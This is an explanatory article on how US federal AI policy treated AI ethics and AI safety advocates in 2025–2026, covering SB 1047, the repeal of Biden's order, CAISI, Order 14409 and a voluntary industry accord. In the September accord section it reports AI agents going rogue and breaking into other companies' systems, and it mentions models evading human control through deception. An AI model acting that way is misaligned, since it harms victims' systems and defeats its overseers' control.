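# AI ethics and AI safety advocates under US deregulation, 2025–2026

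## Who were the two camps, and how did they get on before 2025?

Two groups of researchers and advocates have pressed American governments to regulate artificial intelligence, for different reasons. The AI ethics camp works on harms such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated corporate power. The AI safety camp works on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including misuse (such as a terrorist getting a chatbot's help with a biological weapon) and loss of human control over the systems. When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, the people who took charge of federal AI policy wanted faster development and fewer rules. They attacked AI that supposedly had progressive views built into it as "woke AI", and people who warned of AI catastrophe as "doomers". The two camps, which had argued with each other in public for two years, now had a common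 opponent.

### Concerns, backers and remedies

The ethics camp grew out of academic work on biased algorithms, critical theory and the social study of science. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe its usual view that harmful systems encode and enlarge existing social inequities, so technical fixes alone are not enough. Its members call for disclosure of training data, legal accountability for the companies that build and deploy AI, and a say for the people it affects. Typical organisations are the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded.

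Roytburg and Miller trace the safety camp to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than people might escape human control. Much of the camp's research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its makers intend. The camp has been heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with the resources available. Typical safety organisations include the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. The camp usually proposes testing of the most capable models, independent audits and government tracking of large stocks of computing power. Some members want to pause AI development.

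The two camps had different funders. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded a good deal of other safety work. DAIR opened in 2021 with grants from older philanthropies, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Ethics advocates complained that the safety camp was richer and better organised, but *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) records that some safety advocates disputed this.

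Bristow and colleagues describe the two-camp picture mainly to reject it. Many people fit neither camp, including security specialists, open-source developers, regulators and researchers in poorer countries. Others fit both, and each camp has members on the political left and right. Still, when Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by their vocabulary, they found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp, though they also found that 51 percent of the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both.

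### The pause letter

The quarrel became widely visible in late March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also asked for new regulators, audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

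The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models, which the title likens to parrots that string words together by probability. Three days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but rejected nearly everything else. They wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the machines can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. They blamed longtermism, an outlook that gives great moral weight to people in the far future, for drawing attention away from exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. They also argued that artists, gig workers and migrants facing automated border checks should have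 a voice ahead of technology leaders and of academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money.

Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The Future of Life Institute answered the same day with its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), in which its staff called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning" and pointed to their support for the European Union's AI Act. Gebru and colleagues had overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter did raise propaganda and job losses, though it didn't mention biased decisions or the low pay of people who label training data. Both sides wanted regulation and wanted developers to be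 held accountable for what they built, so the two texts were closer on remedies than their tone suggests. They disagreed about which danger was real and whose account of it governments should trust.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern machine learning, and more than 350 others. The ethics camp took the executives' signatures as a sign that the warning benefited their companies, because they saw no other reason for a company to advertise that its own product could be deadly.

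The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulating the industry and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Alex Hanna of DAIR and the linguist Emily Bender wrote in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in *Scientific American*, that wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and deepfake pornography were already happening while corporate labs steered regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

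Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this distraction argument as a chain of claims. On this account, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they argue for self-regulation. It also helps companies turn public debate towards the future and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. All this takes attention and resources away from people AI is harming now.

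Swoboda and colleagues found most of the links weak. The release of ChatGPT explains both the rush of investment and the rise in worry, so the worry need not have caused the investment. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. Politicians also kept legislating about deepfakes and bias. The philosophers accept that some trade-offs exist, and one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. They mostly argue that nobody has shown the harm, which is weaker than showing there is none.

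Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential-threat headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about extinction throughout. In the second study, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but the drop did not recur in the larger third study. So talk of extinction does not seem to distract the public from present harms such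 as bias, at least for the length of a survey. The experiments did not test whether it diverts grants or legislators' time, which foundations and committees have in fixed amounts.

The safety researchers Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article in *Time*, that present and future harms have the same roots. They gave the example of an American health system that wanted to allocate care by need. Its algorithm used past spending to estimate need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. The designers had failed to specify what they wanted, and in the safety camp's view the same failure in a far more powerful system could be fatal. Competitive pressure and weak accountability make both present and future harms worse, so audits and public oversight of computing power would help with both.

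Whether that argument persuades someone depends on how likely they think it is that people will build AI they cannot control. Bristow and colleagues identify this question as the root of the disagreement. People who think the chance is negligible will regard money spent on preventing it as wasted, whether or not the two problems share roots, while those who think it likely will see work on biased algorithms alone as futile because it leaves the larger danger unaddressed.

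### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the argument reached the California legislature with Senate Bill 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure or help with a chemical, nuclear or biological weapon, and to put safeguards in place. According to his office, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, the bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

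The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored the bill with the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, whose concern was market power. That last sponsor's influence showed in the spring version, which would have made cloud companies and large developers publish their prices and stop favouring some customers over others, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, also made an ethics-camp argument about corporate power. It warned that private donations to the public cluster could lead to regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules for its own benefit.

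The committee's list of supporters that spring consisted mostly of safety research groups and technology startups, but also included an ironworkers' council. By September the coalition was much broader. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) lists the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and more than 180 artists. In *Governor Newsom Time for AI to progress*, Evelina Ayrapetyan and Tim Friedlander, writing for civil society and voice actors, asked the governor to sign both SB 1047 and a bill on training data disclosure, which Gebru and colleagues had demanded the year before. DAIR and AI Now, the research institutes at the centre of the ethics camp, appear on the committee's list as neither supporters nor opponents, and the September release does not mention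 them.

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill and Musk's xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter's account. Anthropic won amendments and then said that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh the costs" (Fortune, 2024). Business groups opposed it to the end. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), they argued that it would make developers liable for what strangers did with modified copies of their models, and so put an end to large open models. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford University, warned of damage to innovation (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

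Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, also used the ethics camp's arguments against the bill. She told Wiener that it seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Wiener replied that his was one bill among many and that he had supported several of the others. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus writes that many see Lofgren as friendly to large technology companies.

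The state senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 9, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. An ethics advocate could have made the same argument, though the Chamber of Commerce had also attacked the focus on computing power a month earlier. Newsom feared, too, that the bill would harm innovation. Wiener retorted that the governor had found the bill both too weak and too strong.

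Newsom had meanwhile signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" within thirty days. Swoboda and colleagues reasonably cite this as evidence against the distraction argument, since in the state where the safety camp lobbied hardest, bills on present harms became law and the bill on catastrophe did not. But Lofgren's letter points to a different problem, which is that an argument first made for stronger regulation of AI companies had become a reason not to regulate the largest of them.

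### Who gained from the quarrel

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 essay by a self-described member of the safety community, discussed the camps' feud alongside the industry's lobbying. IBM had around ten full-time lobbyists on AI and Meta had thirty. Meta's Nick Clegg was urging politicians to focus on current problems rather than speculative ones, and the essay suggested that Meta cared less about current problems than about keeping its critics divided.

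Arnold and Toner made the same case in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (*Lawfare*, August 2024). They listed policies that either camp could back for its own reasons: more AI expertise in government, better measurement of what systems can do, outside audits, public records of incidents, disclosure rules and clear liability. They argued that the camps' attacks on each other were making it easier for industry lobbyists to get their way.

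The argument is plausible, but neither piece identifies a bill that failed because of the feud. *Transformer*'s essay includes counterexamples, since both camps had supported the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Industry money and a Congress that passes little might have produced the same result even if the camps had been united. The ethics camp also had an argument against a truce on the safety camp's terms. If warnings of extinction help companies with publicity, recruitment and investment, as Bristow and colleagues think, such a truce would serve big technology companies too.

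Accelerationists, who want companies to develop and deploy AI as fast as possible with little regulation, rejected both camps. The online movement called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, chose its name to mock effective altruism. The accelerationist outlook overlaps with the ordinary business argument that rules stifle innovation and hand the lead to China, but it goes further and treats caution itself as something to defeat. Arnold and Toner noted that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

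Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, later became the legal tool that mattered most to this group. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, with or without setting a national standard. The moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans proposed in 2025 would have set none. The opponents of SB 1047 were not yet asking for preemption, but they were already making arguments that would support it. The Chamber of Commerce wanted "a national approach" and cited work at the federal AI Safety Institute as proof that the federal government was acting. Wiener said that he too would support a federal law, but that Congress was slow. Preemption mattered to both camps because Congress had passed no broad AI law and the states were where each could hope to win one.

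### Four signs of cooperation or rivalry

Praising unity is easy, so what advocates did after January 2025 is better evidence than what they said. Four kinds of behaviour can be observed.

Joint action is the easiest to spot. It includes letters, coalitions and lobbying campaigns with members from both camps, and it existed before 2025. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter on present harms and emerging threats in October 2023, and the SB 1047 coalition had considerable support from the labour movement. Such alliances can be shallow, because the partners may share only a short-term goal.

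A group's defence of the other camp's laws is more telling, because the group gains little for itself. Examples would be a safety group using staff time and political influence to save a law against algorithmic discrimination, or a civil rights group defending a law on catastrophic risk.

The reverse is a willingness to trade those laws away. Suppose Congress offered a deal that set a federal safety standard for the most capable models but overrode state discrimination laws. A safety group that accepted would be giving up the ethics camp's gains to get the standard. An ethics group could make the opposite trade.

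The last of the four is competition for the same politicians and donors. It can arise without ill will when a senator has room for only one AI bill or a foundation has only one budget line. It is also the hardest to interpret, because two groups that lobby the same senator may be crowding each other out or may be helping to persuade the senator that AI matters.

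## What did Washington dismantle in 2025, and what did it bring back in 2026?

Both camps had supported President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which addressed concerns of each. Donald Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office. His administration then removed most of the civil rights provisions that went with it, but kept a government body for testing powerful models. In 2026, after one such model proved very good at hacking, Trump began asking companies to show these models to the government early.

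### An order with something for each camp

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can't make new law, and any later president can cancel it. The opening of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists discrimination and worker displacement alongside threats to national security as dangers of irresponsible AI.

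For the safety camp, the most important provision was a reporting requirement, which Biden based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies training the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training and how they protected the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

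The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. By outside estimates, no model on the market in 2023 had used that much. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The dangers named in the order were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and a model's evasion of human control through deception. A company that found its model dangerous had to report this but could still release the model.

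Biden's executive order gave more pages to the concerns of AI ethics advocates than to those of safety advocates. It directed the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of civil rights law against algorithmic discrimination and to study the use of AI in sentencing, parole and police surveillance. Other departments had to write guidance on automated decisions about welfare benefits, tenant screening and hiring by federal contractors. The Labor Department had to write principles for employers on job loss and workplace monitoring, and further sections dealt with consumers, patients and students.

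The two agendas differed in legal force. The reporting duty applied to private companies, whereas most of the provisions on rights and work directed agencies to issue advice or use powers they already had.

### Rules for the government's own AI

Firmer rules on rights came five months later and applied to the government itself. On 28 March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*. It required agencies to follow minimum practices whenever they used AI that was "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting".

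AI was rights-impacting if it had a "legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect" on people's civil rights or equal opportunities, according to the definition quoted by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The memo presumed that a long list of uses met this test. The law firm Seyfarth (2024) pointed out to employers that many of these uses involved hiring and other employment decisions. AI was safety-impacting if its failure could hurt people or damage important infrastructure, as with software that controls a power grid or a medical device. Despite its name, this category had little to do with the safety camp's fear of losing control of a frontier model.

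For both kinds, an agency had to assess the likely effects, test the system in realistic conditions and monitor it afterwards. For rights-impacting systems, it also had to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, consult affected groups, notify people the system had harmed, and offer them a human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. After that, according to JD Supra's summary, an agency had to stop using any system that lacked the safeguards, unless it could show that stopping would increase the risks or unacceptably impede its work.

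The memo exempted the intelligence agencies and could not bind state governments. Cody Venzke, an ACLU lawyer, called it "an important step, but only a step" because harmful uses by those agencies and governments remained largely unchecked. Even so, the memo was the closest the ethics camp had come to winning a binding federal rule against algorithmic discrimination.

### The repeal

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. Section 2(ggg) revoked Order 14110, according to the US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, and the companies' duty to report ended with it. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it, so no separate rule remained in force.

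Much of what agencies had written under Biden survived for a time, because revoking Order 14110 didn't cancel the work done under it. Trump dealt with that work three days after the revocation in Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which set a policy of American dominance in AI and called for systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order told three presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110, so that the agencies could suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. One of the three was the venture capitalist David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto. The order also gave OMB sixty days to revise its memo.

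The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) later described all this as the removal of "overreaching and harmful AI policies". The same list includes a July 2025 order against ideological bias in AI the government buys and a December 2025 order against state AI laws. In practice, the administration treated some parts of Biden's programme quite differently from others.

### One category in place of two

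OMB issued its replacement memo, M-25-21, in April 2025, and it kept more of Biden's memo than the rhetoric of the repeal suggested. Agencies still had to have chief AI officers and publish inventories of their AI systems, both part of what PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-24-10* calls the institutional scaffolding built by Biden's memo. The new memo merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, "high-impact AI", for systems with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies had to test such a system and write an impact assessment before using it. Once it was in use, they had to monitor it, maintain human oversight and give people a way to appeal. An agency that could not comply within a year had to stop using the system or obtain a waiver.

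M-25-21 dropped the duties aimed at inequality. It does not require agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, notify people whom a decision has harmed, or let them opt out. A person wrongly rejected by a benefits algorithm may still be able to appeal. But the agency no longer has to check whether the algorithm rejects one racial group more often than another, and most applicants could not discover such a pattern on their own.

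### The order on disparate impact

Trump made a larger change to discrimination law on 23 April 2025, when Order 14281 set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Disparate impact is a legal test that finds discrimination in unequal effects, without proof that anyone intended them. The order didn't single out AI, but it mattered a great deal for AI because software that ranks job applicants has no intentions in the ordinary sense. Even if its maker has removed race and sex from the data, the software can disadvantage Black applicants by relying on postcodes or gaps in employment. Without the disparate-impact test, a regulator has to show that somebody intended this.

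Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority and to reconsider the ones already under way. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which polices discrimination at work, had taken its guidance on AI and hiring off its website soon after the inauguration. In 2024 Seyfarth expected the commission's advice to develop along the same lines as OMB's memo. Both have since lost their provisions on unequal outcomes.

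But a president cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and people can still sue on that basis without the government's help. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let a case against Workday proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, who said the company's screening software had unlawfully disadvantaged them. The order ended federal enforcement and left it to private plaintiffs, who rarely have access to an employer's data before they sue.

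### The testing body drops "safety" from its name

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, had housed the AI Safety Institute since late 2023. The institute tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and ran a consortium of outside companies, universities and advocacy groups. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent consortium members a new research agreement. It no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, and it dropped a passage that had encouraged work on the problem of models discriminating by race, gender, age or wealth. The new agreement instead asked members to reduce "ideological bias".

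The deletions affected both camps equally, and for a few months both seemed likely to lose equally. In June 2025, though, the Commerce Department renamed the Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its task to working with companies on demonstrable risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Those subjects had been central to the safety camp's case for regulation. The voluntary agreements stayed in force. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and called for investment in research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk.

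That same month the journalist Sharon Goldman observed that both camps had been displaced. This was a fair description of who influenced the president. Accelerationists had influence over federal policy, while bias researchers and people who wanted to slow AI down did not. But the Action Plan had already included some of the safety camp's subjects without calling them safety.

### Claude Mythos and the order Trump would not sign

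In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a notable ability to find and exploit serious software flaws, and at first released it to only about fifty organisations. Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI system capable of hacking, drew attention to what frontier models could do to infrastructure such as banks and power companies. According to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, this effectively reshaped the administration's approach to AI. The government's own networks depended on the kind of software such a model could break into.

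Officials drafted an order that would have given the government access to advanced models 90 days before release (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Trump was due to sign it in the Oval Office on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled that day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he would do nothing to "get in the way of that lead" (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, and other industry leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

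Twelve days later he signed a weaker version in private. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as the outcome of a debate inside the administration between national cybersecurity and support for AI development. The signed version's review period was a third as long as the draft's, which suggests that the side supporting AI development had more influence.

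### What Order 14409 asks for

Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a three-step procedure. First, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then choose to give the government access to such a model. Finally, the developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can repair their systems before attackers have it.

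The order provides for access for "up to 30 days" before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so a developer could offer two days and still be within the framework. News reports generally described this as a 30-day review before release, which is stricter than the text. The order also rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. In a social media post, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all, because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted in Daily, Halse and colleagues, *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security*).

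The new framework improves on Biden's reporting duty in one respect, because its trigger is based on what a model can do. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was only a rough proxy for ability, and training methods have since become more efficient. In most other respects the new framework is narrower. It covers only hacking, leaving out biological weapons and deception of human overseers, and its tests are secret. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency run it, and they only have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent.

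The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as giving a system human values, to AI security, which means protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. According to the briefing, the review could leave gaps if large developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the dangers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wanted mandatory reviews for such reasons, Roll Call reported. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that the accelerationists had still prevailed in June.

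Some evidence points the other way. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advised companies that the voluntary framework could become a basis for more federal oversight. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the government was prepared to compel a developer when it was worried enough, even while its written policy was voluntary. When the government improvises like this, neither companies nor the public can tell where the limits are.

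Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI models and make sure they were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operated within the law. Alignment researchers have worked on those properties for years. The memorandum treats them as qualities a buyer wants in a weapon or an analyst's tool, which may bring money to the research without giving its advocates any say in policy.

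CAISI had published some of its evaluations, including a long one in September 2025 on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but in 2026 the administration halted CAISI's public reports. Both camps had asked for outside scrutiny of AI developers, which a classified test followed by a private conversation with the developer does not provide.

### The September accord

By September 2026, the worry included AI agents hacking by themselves as well as people using AI to hack. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their own AI agents had gone rogue and broken into other companies' systems. One of the victims was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, weeks before the midterm elections, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies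 had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow development.

On 29 September Trump signed two documents, one of them an executive order directing agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the new term covers the same things the law already defined as AI, and that existing rules and contracts are exempt. Trump gave his science adviser sixty days to propose a new definition to Congress. The order imposed no safety requirements. Safety advocates had for years used "superintelligence" to mean a future machine far more capable than people, so the change may make their warnings harder to follow.

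The other document was an accord with six companies, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signing for his company. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its terms. Each company promises to:

- monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models in training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
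- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- set up an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and oversee repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

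The accord does not legally bind the companies, though Trump called it "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). It also names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Companies don't have to publish their audits, show them to the government, or hold back a model that fails. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the question is a good one because each company chooses its own auditor.

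*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) adds that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Trump said he might appoint a committee of about ten people to oversee the arrangement. Earlier that day, he had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails".

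The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could in theory penalize a company for breaking a promise about audits, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers and has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. But Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Private lawsuits may have more effect. Duball mentions a class action that a law firm and a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

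Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. Congress seemed unlikely to provide any of these soon. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles his chamber's AI task force had set out, and that consensus was hard to reach.

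### Did catastrophic risk return while rights did not?

Federal policy appears to have taken up catastrophic risk again as a national security issue without restoring any protections for rights, though this summary may be too simple. The table shows what happened to the main provisions.

| Provision under Biden | What happened in 2025 | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report large training runs and safety tests | Repealed | Restored in another form: voluntary early access for models with strong hacking ability, and unenforceable promises of audits |
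| Government testing of frontier models | Kept; Safety Institute renamed CAISI | Kept, but public reports halted |
| "Safety", "responsible AI" and "fairness" in NIST's consortium agreement | Removed | Not restored, though the renamed consortium has a task group on bias |
| Safeguards for government AI that affects rights or safety | Replaced by "high-impact AI" rules | Kept in part: testing, human oversight and appeals |
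| Agencies must look for algorithmic discrimination, notify people harmed and offer an opt-out | Removed | Not restored |
| Federal enforcement against algorithmic discrimination | Coordination repealed; disparate-impact cases given low priority | Not restored; private lawsuits continue |
| Principles on job loss and workplace monitoring | Repealed | Not restored; the Action Plan offered retraining and research on jobs |

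The claim about catastrophic risk is mostly right for the June order, which treats AI as a weapon for hackers and puts intelligence agencies and cyber defenders in charge. It is less accurate for September, when a promise to monitor alignment and stop models from entering systems "in unintended ways" addressed the safety camp's original concern, machines that act against their makers' wishes. The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But "returned" is too strong for promises that nobody can enforce, and Washington had never dropped parts of the agenda. The Action Plan had directed CAISI to look for cyber, biological and chemical dangers nine months before Mythos.

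On rights, the claim holds for unequal outcomes. Nothing that Trump signed in June or September 2026 revived federal efforts to find algorithmic discrimination, and the accord does not mention bias or workers. But some present harms did get federal attention. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them. In September 2025 the FTC demanded information from seven companies about the effects of companion chatbots on children. The administration was willing to act on harms to an identifiable victim, particularly a woman or a child, but objected to the idea that a system can wrong a whole group through statistical disparities in its results. Technical staff still worked on bias through a task group in NIST's consortium, but the group can only recommend methods,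 and the consortium's agreement no longer includes fairness in the expertise requested of members.

The rules on high-impact AI are mandatory for the agencies they cover, and they protect rights as well as physical safety. An official who uses an untested algorithm to cut off someone's benefits, for example, breaks a White House rule. Everything the safety camp regained is optional, so a company can release a frontier model without showing it to anyone first and break no federal rule.

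The safety camp's issues also returned to the federal agenda without much help from its members. Mythos and the rogue agents frightened officials who had ignored years of warnings, because the damage was to networks those officials were responsible for. Discriminatory software rarely causes that kind of incident. Its victims are scattered and often don't know an algorithm was involved, and by 2026 the federal government had stopped requiring its own agencies to look for them.

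## Why did accelerationists call both bias work and alignment censorship?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thought that people who studied biased algorithms and people who studied alignment were working on one project, to control what AI systems may output. The same idea lay behind NIST's decision in early 2025 to stop asking for either "AI safety" or "AI fairness".

### From content moderation to chatbots

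Andreessen set out the argument in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He started with social media, accepting that every platform has to ban some things, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. But once a company has a system for removing the worst material, he wrote, government agencies and activists press it to remove more and more, until it suppresses opinions that are legal.

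Andreessen then claimed that the same demands were moving to AI. He called "algorithmic bias" the "mathematical counterpart" of hate speech, and thought activists were carrying their demands about both, and about misinformation, into the field of "AI alignment". Developers who align a model with human values have to choose whose values to use, and Andreessen said a small, partisan elite on the American coasts would make that choice. He also expected AI to become "the control layer for everything", so whoever set its values would have far more power than any social media moderator.

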